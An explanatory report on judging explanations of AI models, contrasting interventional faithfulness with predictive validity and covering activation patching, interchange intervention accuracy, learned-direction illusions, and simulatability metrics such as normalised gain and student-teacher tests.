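# Judging Explanations of AI Models by How Well They Predict Behaviour on New Inputs

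## What are the two ways of judging an explanation of a model?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gives its outputs, in terms a person can follow. People ask for explanations because training, rather than a programmer, sets a modern model's rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples, and the finished parameters do not read like rules. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainability, have many ways of producing explanations but have had more trouble agreeing on what makes one good.

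Most discussion focuses on two tests. The first is to change the part or factor identified in the explanation and check whether the model's output changes accordingly. The second is to have someone read the explanation and predict the model's behaviour on new inputs; the explanation is good if it improves the predictions. The model being explained is called the *target model* (some papers use "task model" or "reference model"), and the person or second AI model that makes the predictions is called the *simulator*.

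### The main kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. If a model classes a film review as negative, the words "dull" and "overlong" might get high scores and "the" a score near zero. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, groups the methods for computing these scores into families. The simplest methods delete or mask one word at a time and record how much the output changes. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, estimate what a word adds to many combinations of the other words. LIME makes many altered copies of the review, collects the target model's output on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. This sum is a simple model of how the target model behaves on inputs close to the original review, and its weights are the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026),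 in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, turn attribution scores into plain statements that begin "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

A *concept explanation* uses ideas that a person would recognise. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that assigns an occupation to a short biography. Analysing the model's internal computations reveals a recurring pattern behind the output "dentist", and the explanation describes that pattern with associated terms, including "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth".

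Other explanations describe pieces of the network. A *neuron* is a single unit whose activity rises and falls with the input. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. One might read "activates on full stops". A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together produce an output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces one in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates an internal feature for "Dallas is in Texas" and connects it to another for "the capital of Texas is Austin". A newer technique, the subject of Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), describes a model's internal state without cataloguing its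 parts. One copy of the target model turns the state into a few fragments of English, and a second copy has to rebuild the state from the English alone.

A language model can also give a *self-explanation*, a written account of why it produced an output. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, and Claude describes the standard school method of carrying the one. The model may or may not have computed the sum that way. A self-explanation can come before or after the answer, and the reasoning text a model writes before its answer is called a *chain of thought*.

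### One loan refusal

Suppose a bank's model reads four facts about an applicant (income, existing debts, years in the current job, postcode) and returns "approve" or "refuse". An applicant who earns 24,000 a year receives a refusal with a one-line explanation that income decided it.

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is accurate. This one would convince a loan officer, because banks care about income and 24,000 is not much. But the officer's agreement would come from general beliefs about banks, so it is not evidence about this model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged the field to keep plausibility separate from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They argue that people who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful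 would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and who assumes the model used that reason. A plausible but false reason may be the worst case in that situation.

*Interventional faithfulness* is the degree to which changing what an explanation names changes the model's output as the explanation implies it should. To test the explanation's claim about income, someone runs the same application again, changing only the income to 60,000. The model should now approve it. If they change only the postcode, the model should still refuse. A researcher with access to the network's internals can instead leave the application unchanged and alter the components that carry the income figure. According to Šekrst and Geld, intervention has been the field's method of verification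 for most of its short history. They see its strength in the independence of the check, because a wrong account of the model predicts a change that doesn't happen.

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which an explanation improves prediction of the target model's outputs on inputs it was not derived from. A simulator reads the explanation for the refused application, "income decided it", and then predicts whether the model will approve or refuse each of fifty others. The score counts the predictions that match the model's decisions, even when those decisions are bad. The test is also run without the explanation to get a baseline, because most people would guess unaided that a bank turns down low earners.

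The two tests can give different results for the same explanation. Suppose the model ignores income and goes by postcode, and nearly all of the bank's low earners live in the same few postcodes. Raising the income on the form then changes nothing, so the explanation fails the intervention test, but a simulator who sorts applications by income will still get most of them right. Or suppose income did decide the case, but the model has a different cut-off for every level of debt. The explanation passes the intervention test, but the simulator can't tell from it what the model will decide for an applicant who earns 35,000 and is paying off a car.

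The two tests can be hard to tell apart, because changing the income on a form is an intervention that also produces a new input. They differ in where the expected result comes from. A tester who intervenes takes both the change and the expected result directly from the explanation. In a predictive test, the new inputs come from elsewhere, and the simulator has to work out what the explanation implies for them. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, draw much the same contrast between their tests on people and automatic metrics that mask "important" words. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, observe that researchers studying model internals often predict how a model will respond when someone alters its parts, but rarely what it will do with unseen data.

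The literature uses "faithfulness" for both properties. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs, which is what this report calls predictive validity. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise count a person's success in reproducing the model's decisions from an explanation among the existing tests of faithfulness. An explanation reported as "faithful" may therefore have been judged by either test, and the qualifier "interventional" is meant to prevent this confusion. Both definitions also allow for degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a yes-or-no standard would fail every explanation, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always differ from it on some input.

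Sun also lists *utility*, which is whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal such as a better decision. Predictive validity is narrower because it covers only one goal, predicting the target model's output. An explanation can be useful without being true of the model, as a hypothetical case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users do better at their task because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model decided.

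### From stepping through a model to predicting it

The predictive test grew out of a stricter idea. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model "simulatable" if a person, given its input and parameters, could work through every calculation in reasonable time and arrive at the output. Simulatability in this sense is a property of the model. Small models have it, such as a short decision tree or a score that adds up five numbers, but any type of model loses it once it grows large enough. In Lipton's view, a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton put explanations added after training in a separate category, and warned that developers who tune them to satisfy readers may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are plausible but misleading.

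Nobody can step through a large network by hand. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two less demanding tasks for experiments with lay people. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they receive an explanation, an input and the model's output, and say what must change for the model to give a different output.

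Hase and Bansal soon changed both tasks. They pointed out that forward simulation as first proposed is often trivial, because many explanations reveal the output. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. They therefore kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs. In *forward simulation*, a simulator now usually studies explanations, mostly of other inputs, and then predicts the output for a new one. They also changed the counterfactual task, because asking people to invent edits is hard to do on a large scale. In their version of *counterfactual simulation*, the simulator sees an input with its output and explanation, and predicts the output for a changed version of that input. In the bank example, the changed input would be the same applicant with half the debts. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a language model that assesses two patients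 for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, but the model gives them different answers. A reader could have predicted the change from an explanation of the first answer that mentioned age, but not from one that focused on chest pain and cholesterol.

The meaning of *simulatability* has changed, and most authors now use it for how well a simulator can predict the target model's outputs with the help of an explanation. Hong and Roth value it as a common measure for different kinds of explanation. For example, one can judge both a highlighted sentence and a paragraph of self-explanation by whether they help a reader predict the model's outputs.

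The source of the test inputs matters. A *held-out input* was not used to produce the explanation but comes from the same distribution as the inputs that were, such as next month's applicants at the same branch. A *shifted input*, or "out-of-distribution" input, comes from a different distribution, such as applicants in a country the bank has just entered. Shifts can also arise because people react to the model. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, which is used to calculate credit scores, by requesting higher credit limits and spending as before. Once enough of them do so, a good ratio no longer indicates the same kind of borrower as it did in the training data.

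Held-out inputs drawn from familiar data cannot distinguish between two explanations that agree everywhere in that data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of a model translating into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to take a gender. One neuron makes the model write the masculine article *el*, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "This neuron responds to doctors" and "this neuron responds to men" then fit every held-out sentence equally well, although a neuron for doctors would make the model biased and a neuron for men would not. A sentence from outside that data, such as one about a male nurse, is needed to tell which explanation is right. OpenAI similarly cautioned that even a high-scoring description of a neuron could do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because it describes a correlation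 and not the mechanism behind it.

### Why the choice of test matters

People often want an explanation of a model because they can't test it on every input. When discussing safety, Doshi-Velez and Kim write that a complex system is "almost never completely testable" and that no one can list all the situations in which it might fail. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Even the four-line loan form, with 100 possible levels of income, 100 of debt, 40 lengths of service and 1,000 postcodes, allows 400 million applications. A computer could run them all, but no one could read through the results to find the unfair ones.

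An explanation used in place of tests nobody will run has to hold on the untested inputs, and predictive validity attempts to measure whether it does. To stop a loan model from relying on postcodes, however, an engineer has to know which component to change, and a good forecast of the model's behaviour does not identify that component. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between fixing a model, which requires causal claims that an experiment could refute, and anticipating failures before release, which requires claims that predict.

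A person affected by a decision may need both. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports a judgment about an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and to challenge it. The explanation "income decided it" might fit nearly every application in a bank's files. But if the model actually uses postcode, a refused applicant who finds a better-paid job and applies again from the same address will be refused again.

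## What does an intervention on a model's internals test?

Changing the income on a loan form can show that income affects a network's decision, but not how the network uses the figure. To test a claim about that, researchers change the network's *activations*, the numbers its units compute while it processes an input. The network computes them in layers, each using the activations of the one before, so a change in one layer can affect the output. This work belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. It has an advantage over most causal research because, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, a network is a closed system in which researchers can observe and alter everything. The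 hard part is deciding what to alter and what to conclude when the output changes.

### Ablation and patching

*Ablation* removes or neutralises a component. A researcher runs the model on an input, then sets the component's activations to zero (or to their average over many inputs) and runs the model again. If the model no longer completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", the answer depended on that component.

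If ablating a component changes the output, we still don't know what the component contributed. It might hold the fact about Paris, or later layers might malfunction because they receive a zero that never occurs in normal use. An unchanged output is ambiguous too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that normally inactive backup components can start working when another component is knocked out.

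*Activation patching* replaces a component's activations with ones from a run on a different input. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", substituting the stored activations. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. Patching is more informative than ablation because it should produce one particular wrong answer, which random damage would rarely do.

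*Interchange intervention* is another name for the same operation. The *base* input receives the patch, and the *source* input supplies it. The name comes from work in which researchers make the same swap in a simple algorithm and check whether the network's output changes to match the algorithm's.

### Does the network compute (a + b) + c?

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three single-digit numbers. Suppose a researcher claims that the network first adds a and b, stores the partial sum at a location L, and then adds c. The network's correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that computed a + (b + c) would give the same answers.

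With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, the algorithm returns 6 for the base without intervention. If the researcher replaces its partial sum with the one from the source, 4 + 5 = 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher runs the source, copies the activations at L, runs the base with them pasted in, and reads the output. If the claim is correct, the output should be 12. An output of 6 would mean that the swap at L made no difference, and 15 would suggest that L carries information about all three numbers.

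A single output of 12 is weak evidence, however. Each source number is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so a location that held b + c would also produce 12, from 1 + 5 + 6. With 4, 5, 9 as the source, the claim still predicts 12, but a location holding b + c would give 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the model's output to match the prediction for every pair of inputs. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, and a computer can test them all. The researcher also has to find the location that holds c and test it the same way.

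If the network and the algorithm respond the same way to all the matched interventions, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. The comparison depends on an *alignment*, which assigns each variable in the algorithm its own part of the network. Some of the network's units may have no counterpart in the algorithm, so a short algorithm can describe a large network.

This is a stricter standard than finding the partial sum somewhere in the activations. Researchers often look for information by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads it off the activations. But a network can carry information that it never uses, and the 2021 paper presents a constructed example in which a probe succeeds on activations that don't affect the output. Swapping those activations leaves the output unchanged, so they would fail the interchange test.

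### Interchange intervention accuracy

Networks trained on complex tasks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the two agree. This is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

IIA = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Here n is the number of base and source pairs. For each pair i, mᵢ is 1 if Net(bᵢ, L ← sᵢ) = Alg(bᵢ, V ← sᵢ), and 0 otherwise. Net(b, L ← s) is the network's output on base b when location L holds the activations from source s. Alg(b, V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when its variable V is set to the value it takes on s. The definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) averages over every combination of inputs. That is impossible for language models, and *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang,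 Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses randomly sampled pairs.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that when base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement between the network's outputs and the algorithm's. The test is harder when the source differs from the base. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes two true-or-false values and is correct on all four possible inputs, but has an IIA of only 81.25%. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and the algorithm has two variables to swap, so there are 32 interventions, and the network and algorithm disagreed on six of them.

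The method has also revealed differences between trained language models. In the 2021 study, the researchers trained two networks to judge how one sentence is logically related to another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A network based on the language model BERT reached about 88% accuracy on a hard test, while an older design called an LSTM reached about 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network had partly adopted the tree-like procedure that generated the correct labels, but revealed no such structure in the LSTM.

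### Deleting the words an explanation names

Feature attributions allow a simpler version of this test, because the tester can edit the text instead of the model's internals. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being negative, and the attribution names "dull" and "overlong". *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in that probability when the tester deletes the named words. If the probability drops to 0.35, comprehensiveness is 0.60, and a higher value is better for the explanation. *Sufficiency* is the fall when the tester keeps only the named words. If the probability is 0.90 for "dull overlong" alone, sufficiency is 0.05, and a lower value is better.

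The two scores can disagree. If the review also calls the film "tedious", the model may still be confident after the tester deletes "dull" and "overlong". Comprehensiveness is then poor, even though those two words would have been enough by themselves to produce the prediction. Backup components cause a similar problem in ablation. Deletion also leaves text unlike anything in the model's training data, such as "The film was and", so part of a fall in probability may come from the broken sentence rather than the loss of the named words.

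### What a pass licenses

A high score supports a claim only about the interventions that the researchers ran. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines an algorithm with 100% IIA as a faithful explanation of the network "under the set of interventions we perform". *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions those should be. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the claim is also relative to one alignment, so the same algorithm may fail when researchers match it to other parts of the network.

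Such a pass can support some forecasts. If an algorithm matches a network on a large random sample of pairs, it will probably match on further inputs of the same kind, and someone can run the algorithm to predict the outputs. The match may not hold on shifted inputs. The adding network could pass all million tests on single digits and still fail on 12 + 30 + 5, because it might represent partial sums as one of nineteen patterns, for 0 to 18, and have none for 42. An ablation may also have a different effect on shifted data.

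Many explanations also cover just one step of a computation. In the landmark experiment, the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris comes from the network, and the researcher only moves it from one run to another. A simulator who learns which component matters for recalling locations still can't tell what the model will answer about a landmark in Brussels, or whether it will be right. Because IIA is an average, a simulator who knows that it is 90% still has to guess which inputs fall in the other 10%. Researchers have to test separately whether knowing internal variables improves forecasts, as Huang and colleagues did when they used such variables to predict whether a model's answers would be correct.

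### Patching along a learned direction

The patches so far have replaced whole components, but networks often spread a piece of information over many units, each of which also has other functions. Researchers therefore patch along a *direction*, a weighted combination of units, and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. Several directions together define a *subspace*. To patch from input A into input B along a direction v of length 1, researchers add (p_A − p_B)v to B's activations, where p_A and p_B measure how far each input's activations extend along v. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns v by adjusting its weights until the patched network gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

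Makelov and colleagues showed that this search can find a direction that controls the output through a pathway the network does not normally use. They illustrate this with a network of three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second connects to the output with weight 2 but is always zero. The third copies the input and connects to the output with weight 1, so it alone determines the network's output.

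For an input of 1 the units hold (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they hold (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Patching along an equal mix of the first two units has the same effect. The runs differ by 4 on the first unit and by 0 on the second, and the patch spreads that difference over both, adding 2 to each. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit still holds 1. This happens because the patch uses the difference in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally dormant but does affect the output.

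The same thing can happen in a language model. Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences that name two people and break off just as one of them gives something to the other, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that components called attention heads work out which position holds the repeated name and pass that on to later heads, which copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a block of units between these two groups of heads, had no significant role. The researchers ran DAS on this block and, for comparison, on the *residual stream*, the running total to which all components at that position add their results. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name. A fall of more than 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average, which was the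 aim.

| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

All three patches have similar effects in the residual stream. In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output removes most of the effect, and replacing the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. The test sentences used different names, objects and templates, so the learned direction was not overfitted to particular sentences. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

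Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, dispute that this is an illusion. They applied the same check to the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier. Removing its disconnected part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. The check therefore rejects a sound explanation. They also argue that the GPT-2 result is too weak to mislead anyone, because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would interpret as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues ran a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, training each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will overfit.

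The objection about the toy network is fair, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the labels there depend on the choice of coordinates. On GPT-2, they reasonably answer that several components usually share a task, so a component that shifts the preference by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Both groups obtained similar accuracies and disagree mainly about what a partial effect means.

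Later work suggests that the discrepancy between a part and the whole is common. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the toy network, patching all three units raises the output by 4, which is the sum of +4 from the third unit, +4 from the equal mix of the first two, and −4 from the mix in which those two have opposite signs.

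Tanyel and Ayvaz then measured how far DAS overshoots the effect of replacing the entire input. In six small language models given film-review sentences, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far. Standard DAS training rewards ever larger effects. When they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, the result came close to that target in all fourteen models they tested. Most of the excess therefore came from the method, not the network. They recommend using a patch of the whole state, which involves no training, as the reference for any learned patch.

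### Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

The alignment in DAS is a linear map, which in effect rotates the activations before the swap and rotates them back afterwards. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and networks appear to encode some information non-linearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

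With a flexible enough map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task provably matches any network that solves the task, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, under some fairly mild assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, and must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network also needs enough units to accommodate the algorithm's structure. Roughly, if the activations identify the input, the map can convert them into whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, the reverse map can return activations that happen to lead to the required output, so the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

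This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on the same kind of name-completion task, using the Pythia family of language models. They reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, which could not do the task. The 410-million-parameter model learns the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map reached near-perfect IIA at every stage of training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely. The researchers take this as a hint in favour of linear maps, but say they cannot formally justify preferring them.

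They reply that the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. The proof relies on complete information about the network and amounts to "extreme overfitting", with no guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the IIA was low. They conclude that generalisation to new inputs should be crucial to causal abstraction research, and Wu and colleagues likewise want separate training and test examples for DAS. Such a test would expose a map that has memorised names, but it would not have exposed the direction in GPT-2's MLP, which kept its effect on names absent from its training data.

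## How is the predictive value of an explanation measured?

The predictive test has two rounds. In the first, the simulator receives an input and the target model's output on it, then predicts the model's output on a new test input. In the second, it also receives an explanation of the original output. The researcher then runs the model on the test inputs and counts the correct predictions in each round.

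Hong and Roth write the simulator's prediction as P(x, y, x′) without the explanation and P(x, y, e, x′) with it. P is the simulator, x the original input, y the target model's output on x, x′ the test input and e the explanation. The two predictions differ only in whether the simulator is given e, so the change in accuracy measures the effect of e.

### Gain, normalised gain and the noise ceiling

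*Simulatability gain* is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it:

gain = A_with − A_without

If a simulator is right on 70% of the test inputs without the explanation and on 80% with it, the net gain is 10 percentage points. The explanation may have corrected 15 predictions in every 100 and made 5 correct ones wrong.

Ten points are harder to gain from a higher starting point, and from 95% nobody can gain them. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the *normalised simulatability gain*, or NSG:

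NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

In the example, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, so the explanation removed a third of the simulator's errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means the explanation misled the simulator. The scale is lopsided, because NSG cannot exceed 1 but a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% gives −2. It is also unstable when the baseline is high. If a simulator gets 98 out of 100 right unaided, one more correct prediction raises NSG from 0 to 0.5.

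No explanation can eliminate every prediction error, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on different runs. If a model approves an application in eight runs out of ten, the best possible prediction is "approve", which will be wrong a fifth of the time. The highest accuracy that this randomness allows over all the test inputs is called the *noise ceiling*. If the ceiling is 90%, an explanation that raises the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 80% achieves half of the possible 20-point improvement, although its NSG is one third.

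Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest achievable NSG for two models by asking each the same questions many times and scoring an "oracle" that always predicts the model's most frequent answer. The oracle would reach 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations reached similar scores for the two models, 35.6% and 34.9%, but these are 46% and 38% of the achievable NSG.

An accurate explanation can also score badly when the model's choice is random. In a dilemma about a car crash, GPT-5.2 explained that the outcomes were equally bad and that it had picked one arbitrarily because it had to choose. This may well be true, but it doesn't help anyone predict a single answer. The explanation could get credit only if the test scored predicted probabilities.

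### Precision and generality

An earlier pair of measures uses only the round with the explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) starts with a model that answers a question and explains its answer, for example that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A language model then writes new questions that the explanation should settle, such as whether penguins can fly. The simulator infers the answer that the explanation implies, or marks the question as *unsimulatable* if it implies none. If the question is whether pigs can use chopsticks, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies a "yes", but "omnivores can eat meat" implies no answer. Simulators have to follow the explanation even when it is false. If the model says an elephant weighs one pound, they should expect it to answer that an elephant can't defeat a tiger.

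*Simulation precision* is the share of simulatable questions on which the inferred answer matches the model's:

precision = (1/|C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = M(x′)]

C* is the set of simulatable questions and |C*| their number. The simulator infers h(x′), the model answers M(x′), and the bracket counts 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. *Simulation generality* measures how varied those questions are:

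generality = 1 − the average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different questions in C*

The similarity score α can be the share of content words that two questions have in common. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one content word out of three, so α is 1/3. If every pair had this score, generality would be 2/3. The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" should score higher on generality than "Muslims do not consume pork", because it applies to a wider range of questions.

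Neither measure penalises an explanation for questions where it doesn't let a reader predict the model's answer. On a set of factual yes-or-no questions, fewer than 60% of the newly written questions were simulatable, and both formulas exclude the rest.

### Why the baseline is indispensable

Chen and colleagues found a precision of roughly 80% on those questions, but this figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. The model often gives the right answer and readers often know it, so readers might have predicted 75% of the model's answers without the explanations. The explanations would then have added little. If readers could have predicted only 50% unaided, the explanations would have helped much more.

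As a different control, Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This confirms that the measure can detect a very bad explanation. But the simulators were told to follow whatever they read, so the fall shows that a false explanation misleads them without showing how much a true one adds to what they already knew. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and the study by Mayne and colleagues both add the missing round.

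The measured gain also depends on what the simulator sees in that round. Mayne and colleagues tried a second baseline, in which the simulator saw the test question but not the original question or the model's answer to it. The smallest of the six Qwen 3 models had the lowest gain under the usual baseline but the highest under this one. This model gives the same answer to almost everything, so anyone who has seen one of its answers can predict most of the others. The gain under the second baseline therefore includes accuracy that the answer alone would provide, without the explanation.

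The size of the gain also depends on which simulator reads the explanations. Explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% with Qwen3-32B, and from 77.9% to 83.2% with GPT-5 mini on a smaller sample. Normalising brings the two gains proportionally closer, but they still differ, with NSGs of 34% and 24%.

A baseline does not prevent label leakage. Testing on inputs other than the one explained removes the crudest form of leakage, and some researchers also adjust their scores for leakage.

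### Which inputs to test on

Many tests change only one thing about the original input, so they can't show whether an explanation captures how factors combine, such as when the bank's model has a different income cut-off for each level of debt.

Other edits produce inputs that could not exist. Mayne and colleagues used an existing method to alter one concept at a time in the records of breast cancer patients. One altered record described a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. In employee records, the method produced an executive earning less than $3,000 a month. A model's answer about an impossible patient is little evidence of how it will answer about real ones, and the simulator has no basis for predicting which of the contradictory facts the model will rely on.

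Test inputs can also be too distant from the original. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about two grams and the pea about one. The test question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The model should compare the weights again, but the simulator can't tell from the explanation what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. A wrong prediction may therefore result from this missing information, even if the explanation described the model's reasoning perfectly.

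Chen and colleagues have people fill such gaps with their own knowledge, because asking the model about every missing fact would take too long. They acknowledge that a model might believe pigs are not omnivores, and so answer "no" about pigs and chopsticks. That answer would fully agree with the model's explanation but still count as a miss in the precision score.

Their test is also limited because the new questions are based on the explanation. This keeps them relevant, but a factor the explanation omits may never be tested. If the bank's explanation mentions only income, a question-writer will probably vary income and leave the postcode unchanged. Intervention tests are similar in that the explanation also determines what the tester changes.

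Mayne and colleagues instead take test inputs from real data, without reference to the explanation. Six of their seven datasets are tables, with one row per patient, employee or customer. They group numbers such as age into bands, then count the columns in which two rows differ. This count is called the *Hamming distance*. Two loan applications that differ only in debt and years in the job are at distance 2. For each original row, they collect other rows within distance 2. They include neighbours with different true outcomes, so that a simulator is less likely to succeed by always repeating the answer for the original row.

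The choice of maximum distance affects the NSG score. When Mayne and colleagues raised it from 1 to 3 and then to 5 for Qwen3-32B, NSG fell each time. NSG scores are therefore comparable only if they come from similar sets of test inputs.

Real neighbours also have a drawback, because they preserve the correlations in the data. If the bank's model uses postcode but an explanation names income, the explanation would still predict the model's decisions well on real neighbours. Unnatural edits that break the correlation between income and postcode would reveal the error. Chen and colleagues conclude that users and developers should choose test inputs according to the situations they care about.

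### Replacing the reader with a student

Human readers are slow and expensive, and Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, replace them with a second network. They compare it to an applicant who studies a university's past admissions to work out what the committee wants. The target model is the *teacher*. One copy of a *student* network learns to imitate the teacher from inputs and the teacher's outputs. Another copy learns from the same examples with explanations attached. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs, without any explanations:

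value of the explanations = A(student trained with them) − A(student trained without them)

A is the share of new inputs on which the student agrees with the teacher. The student doesn't see explanations during this test because they could leak the teacher's outputs. For example, a worthless explanation could mark the first word of a review whenever the teacher's output is negative and the second word whenever it is positive. A student who saw these marks during the test could use them to score 100%. Pruthi and colleagues also restrict explanations to forms that people can read, since a complete list of the teacher's weights would let a student copy the teacher exactly.

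In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT model that classified film reviews, and each explanation marked 10% of a review's words. Some students had a training penalty that pushed their *attention*, the weights a network gives to different words, towards the marked words. The others had a second task of predicting the marks. The table gives the percentage of new reviews on which student and teacher agreed. *Integrated gradients* is an attribution method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from blank to the full text.

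| How the words were marked | BERT student, attention penalty, 2,000 reviews | BERT student, second task, 8,000 reviews | LSTM student, second task, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 92.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 |
| At random | 92.4 | 94.5 | 75.8 |
| By position, giving away the label | 88.3 | 93.8 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 95.0 | 77.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 |
| Teacher's attention | 95.2 | 96.6 | 78.1 |

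For the BERT students, the teacher's attention helped most, and marks that only revealed the label made the students worse. LIME made almost no difference, although it had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Pruthi and colleagues attribute those scores to LIME's use of altered copies of the text, which resemble those used by the two metrics.

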